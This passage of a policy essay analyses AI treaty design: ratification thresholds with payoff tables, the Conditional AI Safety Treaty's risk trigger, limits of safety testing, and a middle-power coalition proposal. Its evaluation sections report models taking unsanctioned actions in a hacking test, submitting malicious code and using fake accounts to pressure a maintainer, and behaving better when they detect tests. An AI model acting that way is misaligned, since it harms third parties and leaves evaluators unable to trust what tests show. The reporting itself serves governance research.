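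Barrett concludes that making Kyoto's limits conditional had little effect on what countries did. China and India joined without having to cut emissions. Canada ratified, but by 2005 its emissions were about 30% above its target.

Europe's conditional offers also failed. In 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon and energy tax that would apply only if other rich countries adopted it too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. At Kyoto, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% if the others did the same, but settled for 8%. A conditional offer can still reassure a government that is afraid of acting alone, but it can't persuade one that would rather have no limits at all.

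### Counting ratifications

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans members from possessing nuclear weapons. It could take effect once any 50 states had ratified it, which happened in October 2020, and it entered into force 90 days later. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty has not required any country to dismantle a warhead.

Supporters value the treaty mainly as a way to stigmatise nuclear weapons. A simple count of ratifications suits that purpose because it let them set the standard without the consent of the states they were criticising. An AI pause triggered by a simple count could begin without affecting any large training run, as in the example of Norway and Kenya.

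A treaty can also require every party to ratify before it takes effect. McEvoy and colleagues cite the convention protecting the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, which needed all 13 parties. It opened for signature in 1992 and took effect in 1998. The 1999 revision of the treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe needed all 30 of its parties, but only Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and Ukraine had ratified by August 2006, and it never took effect. Requiring every party to ratify is workable for neighbours cleaning up a shared sea, but it is much riskier for military rivals with other disputes.

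### START II and the cost of adding conditions

START II, a treaty between the United States and Russia, would have banned land-based missiles carrying several independently targeted warheads. Both states had to ratify it, and Russia's ratification law added a condition about missile defences. According to the Arms Control Association's *START II Resolution of Ratification*, Article 9 of that law required the United States to ratify both the 1997 agreements on the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a 1997 protocol to START II.

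Russia's ratification law tied the START II cuts, which both governments had accepted, to missile defence, on which they disagreed. A protocol to the treaty extended the deadlines for eliminating weapons, so the US Senate would have had to vote on START II's terms again, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The law also let Russia withdraw from START II if the United States left the ABM Treaty, according to a translation published by the Federation of American Scientists.

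The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002. Russia then announced that it was no longer bound by START II, and efforts to bring the 1997 package into force ended, according to the Arms Control Association. The two governments had signed a different arms treaty that May.

A government could attach the same kind of condition to an AI treaty. For example, China might ratify a training limit only if the United States lifted its export controls on chips. Each added demand is another measure the other side's legislature could reject, even when both governments accept the limit itself.

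### Ten equal states

Economists call participation conditions minimum participation clauses. According to *International Climate Change Agreements*, from the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, a state loses nothing and changes nothing by joining if the treaty would still be short of its threshold. The last ratification needed has a much larger effect because it commits every member at once.

A simple example shows why a threshold helps. Suppose ten equal states can each restrain their AI development. Restraint lowers a state's own payoff by 4 but raises every state's payoff, including its own, by 1. A state that acts alone loses 3. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 4, for a net gain of 6. But without a threshold, any member could leave, avoid the loss of 4 and give up only 1, so no state restrains itself.

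With a threshold of five, each member gains 1 (5 − 4) if exactly five states join. If one of them leaves, the treaty stops and that state gets 0, so all five stay. A sixth state would get 2 (6 − 4) by joining but 5 by staying out, so it doesn't join.

| Threshold | Each member gains | Each outsider gains | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 7 | 3 | 7 | 42 |
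| 10 | 6 | no outsiders | 60 |

In theory, the best threshold is all ten states. Each state then chooses between a payoff of 6 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't, so every state gains by joining. But if even one refuses, perhaps over an unrelated dispute, all ten get nothing.

States might agree to a threshold even if they don't intend to join. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2003), in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties*, model a game in which countries set the threshold, then decide whether to sign, and finally choose their policies. In their model, only some countries join, and the threshold keeps them from leaving. The outsiders support the threshold because they benefit from the treaty. In the ten-state example, an outsider gets 5 from a treaty among five others and would get nothing if that treaty collapsed.

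A threshold gives states less reason to join if the others would go ahead without reaching it. Suppose the threshold is ten and nine states have ratified. Under the treaty, they should all carry on as before and get 0. If they rewrite the clause and go ahead without the tenth, each gets 5 (9 − 4), and the tenth gets 9, more than the 6 it would have had as a member. A state that expects the others to go ahead anyway therefore has good reason to refuse. The threat to do nothing is more believable at a threshold of five, since the four remaining members would only break even by continuing.

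The IPCC considers such threats not credible in the vast majority of cases, and notes that treaties usually end up with more members than their minimum, so one more departure would not stop them. On this view, the clause mostly helps states coordinate by assuring a willing state that it won't be acting alone. It does less to win over a state that would prefer to benefit from everyone else's restraint. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models to reach a similarly gloomy result, that agreements without outside enforcement achieve little when many countries share a resource.

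### Experiments with thresholds

McEvoy and colleagues tested thresholds on 72 people, who played for 20 rounds in groups of six. Each player started a round with 10 units and could give up all 10 to produce an average of 4.5 units for every player. The group first voted on how many members an agreement needed, and then each player decided whether to join. Players could see how many others had joined, so they knew when their decision was critical.

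In half of the sessions, every contribution helped, so the best result was for all six players to join. Groups adopted a threshold of six in 72% of rounds, and when they did, all six joined about 95% of the time. Overall, players earned 87.5% of the maximum possible, compared with between 22% and about 60% in similar earlier experiments without a threshold.

In the other sessions, only the first three contributions brought any return, so the best result was for three players to join and three to keep their money. Members of such a group gained 3.5 units each on average, and outsiders gained 13.5. Groups that adopted a threshold of three reached it only 47.5% of the time. Players who were needed to reach the threshold often refused to join, giving up their own profit to keep others from profiting more. In 18 of the 31 failures, the player who blocked the agreement had voted for the threshold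 of three.

McEvoy and colleagues explain this as a dislike of inequality, an explanation McEvoy and Stranlund (2020) later developed. Governments may behave differently from people playing for small sums, but legislatures do care about fairness. One American objection to Kyoto was that China had no emissions limit. A threshold that lets a rival stay out may fail politically even when it would leave every member better off.

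Like the referee in the climate game, the software collected contributions automatically once enough players had joined, so the experiment did not test whether members would comply.

### When two states hold most of the capability

States are far from equal in frontier AI capability. Suppose two leaders, A and B, together hold 70% of it. Each of the ten states still loses 4 by restraining itself. Each leader's restraint now gives every state 3.5, and restraint by each of the other eight gives every state 0.375. If all ten join, each state still receives 10 in total, for a net gain of 6 as before.

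| States that restrain themselves | Each member gains | A leader outside gains | Each smaller state outside gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eight smaller states | −1 | 3 | none outside |
| A and the eight smaller states | 2.5 | 6.5 | none outside |
| A and B only | 3 | none outside | 7 |
| All ten | 6 | none outside | none outside |

If the treaty required any eight states to join, it could start without either leader, and its members would then be worse off. A real state that trains no frontier models would give up less than these members do, but its restraint would also achieve less. If the treaty required nine states, it would need at least one leader, but not both. If A joins with the eight smaller states, B gets 6.5 by staying out and only 6 by joining.

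Naming both leaders solves this. Neither can then benefit from the other's restraint without joining, and each chooses between a gain of 3 and nothing, even if no smaller state takes part. But each also has a veto. If B refuses, A loses its gain of 3 and each of the eight smaller states loses 7. Either leader can therefore demand concessions in return for ratifying, as Japan and Canada did with Kyoto. If both hold out for further concessions, the treaty stalls even though both would gain from it.

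A share condition gives drafters some control over each leader's power. If A and B each hold 35%, any threshold above 65% requires both to join. A threshold between 30% and 65% requires at least one of them, but neither can block the treaty alone. A leader that argued for 60% might therefore be planning to stay out and benefit from the other's restraint.

The leaders may also be more likely to join than smaller states. *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022) presents a model in which a country gains by joining only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. Countries of equal population can therefore form a stable group of at most three, while a large country gains more from joining than a small one. If the same rule held for AI capability, A and B would both join, and the eight smaller states would not.

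Cooperation also depends on how many states are in the lead. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999), describes a large difference between a prisoner's dilemma with two players and one with three. Two states that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain full cooperation by retaliating in kind when the other cheats. With three or more, this may fail if the parties can renegotiate, because they may prefer a new deal to carrying out a punishment that also hurts them. If a third country caught up with the United States and China, an agreement would become harder to sustain, and a treaty that named only those two would no longer cover all the leading states.

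### Where the model fits AI badly

In the ten-state example, an outsider benefits from the members' restraint but does them no harm. A country that stays out of an AI pause, however, might use the time to build a lead that the members can never close. If each outsider reduced every member's payoff by half a unit, five members would lose 1.5 each instead of gaining 1, six would break even, and seven would be the smallest group to gain. If the outsider were a leading developer and its lead were decisive, even nine members might lose by continuing the pause.

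Environmental treaties have a milder version of this problem. When some countries restrict an industry, production can move to those that don't, which Barrett calls trade leakage. Members can tax the exports of a factory that moves abroad, and the factory can eventually come back. But if one state gained a military advantage from superintelligence, nobody else might be able to respond. Barrett's argument for cooperation between two states also assumes that they will deal with each other again and can punish cheating then, which fails if the first successful cheat gives one state an advantage the other can't overcome.

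The danger from outsiders can help a treaty with a high threshold. When going ahead without a missing state is worse than having no treaty, it makes the members' threat to do nothing believable, which the IPCC considers rarely the case. If a single outsider's lead lowered each member's payoff by 6, nine states that went ahead without the tenth would end up at −1 each (9 − 4 − 6). They would have no reason to rewrite the clause, so the tenth state could not count on them to restrain themselves if it stayed out.

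The model also assumes that each state's restraint adds a fixed amount of safety. But if one uncontrolled superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe for everyone, restraint by nine states might achieve almost nothing while the tenth keeps developing AI. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* makes a related point about climate: if staying below a catastrophic threshold requires both China and the United States, each has reason to act once it is confident that enough others will. Cooperation becomes much less likely when nobody knows where that threshold lies. Experts disagree widely about how much more capable AI could become before people lose control of it, and a government can always hope that one more training run will be safe.

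Share conditions also need a total that states can measure. Montreal's negotiators used 1986 consumption and Kyoto's used 1990 emissions, both of which were fixed and reasonably well known. An AI treaty could use each state's share of the world's advanced chips, but governments and companies keep some of those figures secret, and the shares can change greatly within a few years. If the treaty fixed a base year, the states with a veto might no longer be the leading developers by the time it took effect. If it used current figures, states would have to agree on each other's chip counts before they could agree that the treaty had taken effect.

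## The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and its risk trigger

Members of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would continue developing AI until public testing bodies judged it too dangerous, and would then have to halt. Its proposers say the treaty needs both the United States and China as members to work, but they include no clause delaying it until both have ratified.

Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, proposed the Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *Time* in November 2024. He thought many people would find PauseAI's demand for an immediate global pause politically unacceptable, because human-level AI might still be a long way off and the technology can do a lot of good. But he also thought a single breakthrough could put human-level AI within a few months' training, so governments needed rules in place beforehand. Members would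 promise to halt potentially unsafe training "once we get too close to loss of control". AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come.

### From company promises to a treaty

Barten took the idea from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 or so signatories include several researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The signatories asked major AI companies to make "if-then" commitments, naming the safety measures they would take if they found particular dangerous abilities in their models. These commitments were meant to apply until governments finished writing regulations.

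Bengio and colleagues recommended that governments adopt policies that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain milestones and relax if progress slows. They also wanted governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying abilities. Barten's treaty is closer to this second recommendation, but states would make the commitment to each other. It also replaces a list of specific abilities with one broad judgement about loss of control, which is much harder to specify in advance.

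*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) had already argued that "responsible scaling", in which companies promise more safeguards as their models improve, would not be enough, and that developers should have to give positive evidence of safety. A treaty would at least make the promise binding, but someone would still have to decide when it applies.

### How a model would pass through the treaty

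In a March 2025 paper, Scholefield and colleagues turned the article into a list of treaty provisions.

If a training run exceeds a compute threshold, the model comes under oversight. The threshold only determines which models to examine and doesn't stop the run. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and decide how to count operations.

The institute tests the model during training, at intervals it has approved. Its staff need more access than an ordinary customer has. At the fullest level, they can inspect the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and train it further to see what else it can do. The institute may also ask for a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk stays below a set level.

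Meanwhile, accredited private auditors check whether an intruder could steal the company's model weights and remove the safety filters, and whether its managers have sound procedures for assessing risk and responding to emergencies. The audits follow the practice of the nuclear industry, where international inspectors read a plant's documents and interview its staff about their attitudes to safety.

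If the institute finds the risk unacceptable, the American government must make sure development stops. Ideally, the same rules would cover military and government projects. They would also cover any international laboratory, whereas several other proposals would let such a laboratory train larger models than anyone else is allowed to. Refusing that exemption makes sense if the main fear is loss of control, since an international laboratory could lose control of a model just as a company could.

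The outline leaves open how much training a pause would stop. In the *Time* article, each member halts all potentially unsafe training within its borders, but in the paper, a state pauses the model that failed. Under the paper's version, if the American model failed first, Chinese companies could keep training until theirs failed too. If the Chinese institute was equally strict, they could not legally get far ahead of the American company, but the United States would lose its lead. The recommendations also have no rule for ending a pause.

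It is also unclear who has the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but their next sentence says states must act if the institutes determine that it does. Inconclusive results are likely to be common, and they would meet neither standard. Bengio and colleagues would put the burden on the developer, who would then have to stop if the results were inconclusive. If the institute had to prove danger instead, the developer could continue.

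The plan's largest gap is when a pause should begin. Barten acknowledged the gap in a reply to a reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, the Effective Altruism Forum version of the article. He wrote that others would have to fill in much of the plan, including "the crucial question of when to pause".

### The 2025 case for talks with China

After the United States and China agreed to temporary tariff cuts in 2025, Barten argued in the South China Morning Post that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should use the opening to negotiate a conditional AI treaty. He wanted China to join the existing network of AI safety institutes, which had left it out. He also suggested that, after a deal, the two countries could govern computing power on equal terms, replacing the unilateral US export controls.

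This would give China something it wants, whereas MIRI's threat to deny chips to non-members puts little pressure on it. But if an AI limit is part of a trade deal, an argument over tariffs could hold up the limit, much as a linked dispute sank START II.

The treaty outline has not changed, and the paper's public record lists only the version of 18 March 2025. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* (2025), Barten listed possible follow-up work on other dangers, such as mass unemployment, and on how well society could defend itself against a hostile AI, but none on the trigger.

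### Why a government might sign

A risk trigger lets governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is sign the same treaty. Barten quotes Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, who compared worry about extinction to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". A government that shares LeCun's view can sign because it doesn't expect the limit ever to apply, and one that expects danger within three years can sign because it does. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about safety cases, which are easy to produce for systems with limited abilities.

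In the two-state game, a state gains by cheating on a joint pause only while the chance of catastrophe is below 10%. This suggests another reason for a risk trigger, because a treaty that halted AI only above that level would require restraint only when both states wanted to maintain it.

But hardly anyone would choose to wait until the chance of catastrophe reached one in ten before pausing. In *Time*, Barten suggested that developers could continue if they showed that the risk of losing control was below about 0.002% per year, the level he said was accepted for nuclear reactors. In the game, a state that cheats when the risk is that low gains almost the full value of winning. A trigger strict enough to keep people safe would therefore start the pause while states could still gain by cheating, so the treaty would need inspections and penalties from the beginning.

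Agreeing to the limit may also now require governments to give something up. In 2024 Barten wrote that all current AI was far below the danger level. In September 2026, OpenAI said it did not believe the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*). A government that takes this seriously would be signing a limit that might apply during its own term in office, which makes the treaty more useful but also makes governments harder to persuade.

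### What tests can establish

Barten's figure of 0.002% a year shows how much the treaty asks of the people doing the testing. It means one loss of control in 50,000 years of operation. To demonstrate that by trial alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 150,000 years of operation, added up over many copies, without a single failure. Nuclear engineers avoid the problem by calculating the risk from the known failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. Nobody has comparable figures for the parts of an AI model. (Scholefield and colleagues cite a looser nuclear goal, less than a 0.01% yearly chance of damage to a reactor's core, and set no number for AI.)

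Their paper acknowledges that researchers do not know how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. A small change in the wording of a question can change the result, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. The British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

A bad test result can be ambiguous too. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone make a bioweapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. Righetti would prefer tests designed to persuade a sceptical minister, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could carry out the work with AI. Such tests would make the trigger more credible, but they would be slow. They also suit misuse better than loss of control, which nobody can safely recreate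 in full.

Since the paper appeared, models have become better at recognising tests. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's figures for its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of automated audits, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little idea of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, which is what an institute would most need to know.

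The evidence points both ways:

- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests.
- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat. It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% and 53%).

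A trigger based on the first set of tests might halt a model that behaves acceptably in use, while one based on the second might pass a model that cheats when it thinks nobody is checking. The second experiment took only a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, so it is much weaker evidence. The two results may also be compatible, because Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its performance substantially. The line in the Fable experiment revealed part of the purpose.

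Institutes would do better to monitor models at work as well as test them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people or AI systems try to provoke bad behaviour, and explains the limits of each. A treaty could require all three. But monitoring a model in public use gives a warning only after its release, and the treaty is meant to stop dangerous models before release.

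### When the institutes disagree

Expert evaluators have already disagreed about a real incident. In July 2026, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had attacked real people and organisations during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), a model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. This caused no real-world harm.

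Anthropic and AISI investigated separately, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were being tested. Under a treaty, the first explanation would support lifting a pause, while the second would support keeping it.

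AISI's researchers also reran the test in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think it is in a simulation. An institute could adopt that as a rule, but a government whose leading company was about to be halted could easily object that the model behaved that way only because it thought its targets were simulated.

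Anthropic and AISI were cooperating and had studied the same incident. An American and a Chinese institute would start with less in common. Barten's article listed China among the countries with an AI safety institute, but the 2025 paper corrects this. China had no official institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work. According to the paper, secrecy may also limit each institute to testing its own country's models in depth. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, and the paper includes no procedure for cases where they don't.

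Suppose each institute misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule for halting a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted | Temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its home institute decides | 20% | 10% | A government puts pressure on its own institute |
| Either institute can halt it | 4% | 19% | A state halts its rival's best model to gain time |
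| Both institutes must agree | 36% | 1% | Each state shields its own developers |

Letting either institute call a halt catches the largest number of dangerous models, so it is the better rule if the main fear is extinction. But it also lets each state hold back the other's industry, so neither is likely to accept it without some appeal to a third party. The figures also make the rule look better than it is, because the second opinion adds little if a model can fool both institutes in the same way. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated, so Chinese testers face the same difficulty as American ones.

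Institutes could settle some disputes by showing each other their evidence, but developers have strong reasons to keep that evidence secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem even within one country. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, had extensive access to Anthropic and could publish its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. If an American institute declared a model too dangerous on evidence like this, the Chinese government would have to take its word. It might reasonably suspect that the United States had other reasons for wanting China to stop as well.

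### When the warning comes late

Even if the institutes agree, they might be too slow. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If, for example, the length of tasks that models could complete doubled every four months, an institute that tested every six months would find them completing tasks nearly three times as long as at the previous test. A model could go from clearly acceptable to clearly unacceptable between two tests, although task length is not a measure of danger.

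Progress may also speed up as AI does more of the research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found abilities advancing at roughly twice their earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase. Using a simple extrapolation, he puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. That depends on the trend continuing, and he notes that the estimates could be wrong, but a treaty that relies on a warning still has to allow for progress this fast.

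More frequent tests would help if AI progressed steadily, but not if it jumped suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, as much as about two years of ordinary progress. Barten used the transformer to argue for having a treaty ready in advance, but it is an equally good reason not to rely on institutes to see the danger coming.

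Another problem with testing a model for danger is that the model must already exist. Pausing its development leaves the weights on the company's computers, where staff could run them or thieves could copy them. The security audits reduce the risk of theft, but to address the risk of staff running the model, the treaty would also need limits on use, which the 2025 recommendations don't set out.

### Halting now or at a warning sign

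Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that states should not wait to set conservative limits, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. They want the limits to take effect before anyone trains a system with those abilities. Once one exists, governments would have to control how people run AI as well as how they train it, which is far more intrusive. Delay also lets chips spread to more places and gives governments time to build secret data centres, making a later halt harder to check.

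Barten and his co-authors have two main reasons for waiting. One is the benefits of AI, since a halt ten years too early would mean losing ten years of better general models. MIRI accepts that loss, though its agreement would reduce it by keeping existing models and specialised systems available. The other reason is political. Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now to build support for stronger measures. Scher and colleagues concede the political point, and in the July 2026 version of their proposal they still write that the will for such an agreement does not exist.

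Each plan depends on political will at a different time. MIRI's plan requires leaders to be alarmed enough to stop before there is a clear warning. The conditional treaty requires them to obey a warning when the newest models are at their most valuable and the evidence may be secret or disputed. Having already signed would make this easier than starting negotiations in a crisis, because the institutes would be in place and governments would be arguing about one finding instead of a whole treaty.

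The practical difference between the conditional treaty and MIRI's agreement depends on the safety margin. Bengio and colleagues write that tests can sometimes reveal dangerous abilities but cannot reliably rule them out, so any decision that relies on a model staying below a red line needs a large margin. The problems that evaluators reported in 2026 strengthen the case for one. But a larger margin means the trigger is met sooner, and a large enough margin would halt frontier training as soon as the conditional treaty took effect. The treaty would then face the same political resistance as MIRI's agreement, and Barten designed it to avoid that resistance.

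## Middle powers committing before the United States and China

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would achieve little unless the United States and China both joined it. Conjecture and ControlAI have proposed an agreement that middle powers could start without either of them. It would take effect once its signatories, whichever states they are, account for at least 20% of world GDP and at least 20% of world population.

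The agreement is mainly meant to put pressure on countries outside it. The limits on AI would come from a separate "verification framework" that the members want every country to accept. For this framework, the drafters suggest Articles IV to IX of the agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI. Unlike MIRI's plan, in which the United States and China agree first and then bring in everyone else, this agreement would start with the other countries, which would then try to bring in those two.

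The drafters start from the weak position of countries that cannot build superintelligence themselves. In what they call the "Vassal's Wager", such a country allies itself with a superpower and hopes that its ally will still respect its sovereignty after gaining a military lead that nobody can challenge. Even if the ally did, the smaller country would still depend on it not to lose control of the technology.

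They give two reasons for waiting until members reach 20%. A coalition of that size would have enough weight to press the superpowers, and middle powers could assemble it without a superpower's help. Before that point, a state that signs doesn't have to antagonise Washington or Beijing by imposing penalties, or make large sacrifices for a coalition too small to have influence. Norway and Kenya could sign and carry on as before while they saw who else was willing, which they couldn't do under Miotti's draft treaty.

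### Which countries would be enough

The rounded shares below are based on the IMF's October 2025 estimates of 2025 GDP and the World Bank's population figures for 2024. Market GDP converts each country's output into dollars at exchange rates. Purchasing-power GDP adjusts for local prices, which gives more weight to countries where goods and labour are cheap.

| Group | Market GDP | Purchasing-power GDP | Population | Reaches both thresholds? |
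|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18% | 14% | 5.5% | No |
| European Union and India | 21.5% | 22.5% | 23% | Yes |
| European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia | 30% | 23% | 9% | No, too few people |
| The group above with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa | 35% | 31% | 21% | Yes |
| India, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Brazil, Indonesia and Mexico | 17% | 22% | 28.5% | Only by purchasing power |

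Population is the harder test for rich countries. India has about 18% of the world's people, so a coalition that includes it needs few other members to pass. Without India, China or the United States, a coalition would need to include about a third of the remaining world population. The large group in the fourth row barely meets this requirement, and it would fail if any one of Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico or Nigeria stayed out.

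The European Union and India could together activate the agreement, but only narrowly. At market exchange rates, their combined share of GDP exceeds the threshold by 1.5 percentage points, and a fall of about 10% in European currencies would eliminate that margin. If the Union's members signed separately and France refused, the combined share would drop below 19%.

The treaty would bind the group in the last row if GDP is measured at purchasing power parity, but not yet if it is measured at market exchange rates. The treaty would therefore have to specify the measure, the year and who does the calculation. Market GDP is the better guide to how much sanctions would hurt, because an American company's revenue from Europe or India depends on exchange rates.

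Neither measure includes control of the chip supply chain, which may matter more than either. MIRI argues that a partial coalition could deter outsiders if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The European Union and India would have ASML, the Dutch maker of essential chip-making machines, but would lack South Korea's memory chips and Japan's materials. The seven countries in the last row would have the memory chips and materials but not ASML. Adding a third test based on the supply chain would make the trigger measure leverage better, but it could give the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea a veto.

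Even a coalition that passes may be weaker than the 20% figure suggests. The United States has about 26% of world GDP at market rates, so the European Union and India would be pressuring an economy larger than theirs combined.

### What happens after activation

Members would first impose comprehensive export controls on AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty as precedents, and the rules also resemble the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with non-members.

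If the European Union and India activated the agreement, ASML would face controls on sales to American and Chinese chip factories, and to Taiwanese ones unless the members found a way to include Taiwan. European and Indian companies would face restrictions on American and Chinese AI services. These restrictions would hurt the companies immediately, while a shortage of new chip-making machines would take longer to slow an American laboratory that already had its chips.

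Penalties would rise as a country outside the verification framework pursued more dangerous research:

1. stronger export controls
2. targeted sanctions
3. broad embargoes
4. full economic isolation

The treaty would define each red line and its penalty in advance, and all members would act together. An outsider would then know the penalty for crossing each line, and if it retaliated, the members would share the damage. The drawback is that if an outsider crossed the red line for an embargo while negotiations were going well, members would still have to impose the embargo or admit that the penalties were not binding.

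In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence, because the coalition would recognise "egregiously dangerous" AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. Scher and colleagues also invoke self-defence, but in their plan the United States and China are enforcers, whereas here either could be the target.

The clause has a weak legal basis. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty cannot bind a state that has not consented to it, so a declaration by the members would not change their duties towards the United States or China. The UN Charter also prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. The clause would mostly be a promise among members not to condemn one another for a strike.

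The drafters defend these measures by contrasting AI with nuclear weapons. Two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely, but the drafters argue that whoever automates every bottleneck in AI research will have a lead that keeps growing. If they are right, a late response is useless. If rivals could keep stealing or copying the leader's advances, waiting would be less dangerous and treating research as an attack would be much harder to justify.

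### Making it better to join than to race

Sanctions are meant to change the payoffs in the game between the two superpowers. In the version with a 5% chance of catastrophe, where winning is worth 10, suppose the coalition's penalties subtract *s* from the payoff of any superpower that builds.

| What the rival does | Payoff from building | Payoff from pausing | Pausing is better when |
|---|---|---|---|
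| Pauses | 5 − *s* | 0 | *s* is above 5 |
| Builds | −4.5 − *s* | −14 | *s* is above 9.5 |

Penalties half as large as the value of winning the race would be enough to keep a joint pause stable, but they would have to be almost as large as that value to make one superpower stop while the other kept racing.

The drafters expect the second task to become easier as the coalition grows. A superpower that joined would also add its own economy to the pressure on its rival. A coalition of the European Union and India would have 21.5% of world GDP at market exchange rates. That share would rise to about 48% if the United States joined, or about 38% if China joined instead. Each superpower could therefore greatly harm the other by joining, and each would have reason to fear being the last one outside. Smaller countries would face similar pressure on a lesser scale, since each new member would raise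 the economic cost of staying out.

The threat of lost trade works best on a government that sees superintelligence as a large commercial prize. A government that expects it to bring permanent military dominance might accept any loss of trade to get it first. The drafters acknowledge that once the superpowers think superintelligence is within reach, even complete economic isolation may not deter them, so the agreement has to come early.

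If China joined before the United States, Washington would probably see the coalition as a Chinese alliance against it, whatever the members intended. The United States might then race harder.

### Pressure on one member at a time

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht calls the proposal an "admirably honest" account of what it would take for middle powers to stop superintelligence, but "an outright impossible sell". He argues that it requires full commitment with no way to back out, and that any member that defected would gain a great deal. He also expects governments that are short of money and worried about their standing to refuse to use their influence on a global mission.

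A reader on LessWrong argued that the agreement spreads the harm from retaliation across all members, but the United States could make offers or threats to each one separately to get it to defect. For example, it might promise chips to the first government that left, or question US military commitments to the last one that stayed.

Alex Amadori, one of the proposal's authors, called this a good point and replied that there had not been time to address it in the first version. He suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect, though these would make governments more reluctant to sign. He put more weight on conviction. He argued that leaders would be hard to bribe if they thought even the best outcome of the race would leave their country at the mercy of the United States, while more superficial motives "could be easy to break".

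The 20% threshold makes the agreement easy for Washington to block during that contest. Washington could stop the European Union and India from activating it by winning over India or France alone.

The United States has already considered making governments choose between its own AI initiative and competing ones. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, describes Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for chips, minerals and AI. Its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. In August 2026, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation, but the wording could also cover an independent coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not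 establish whether the department would send it.

### Dependence on American AI and chips
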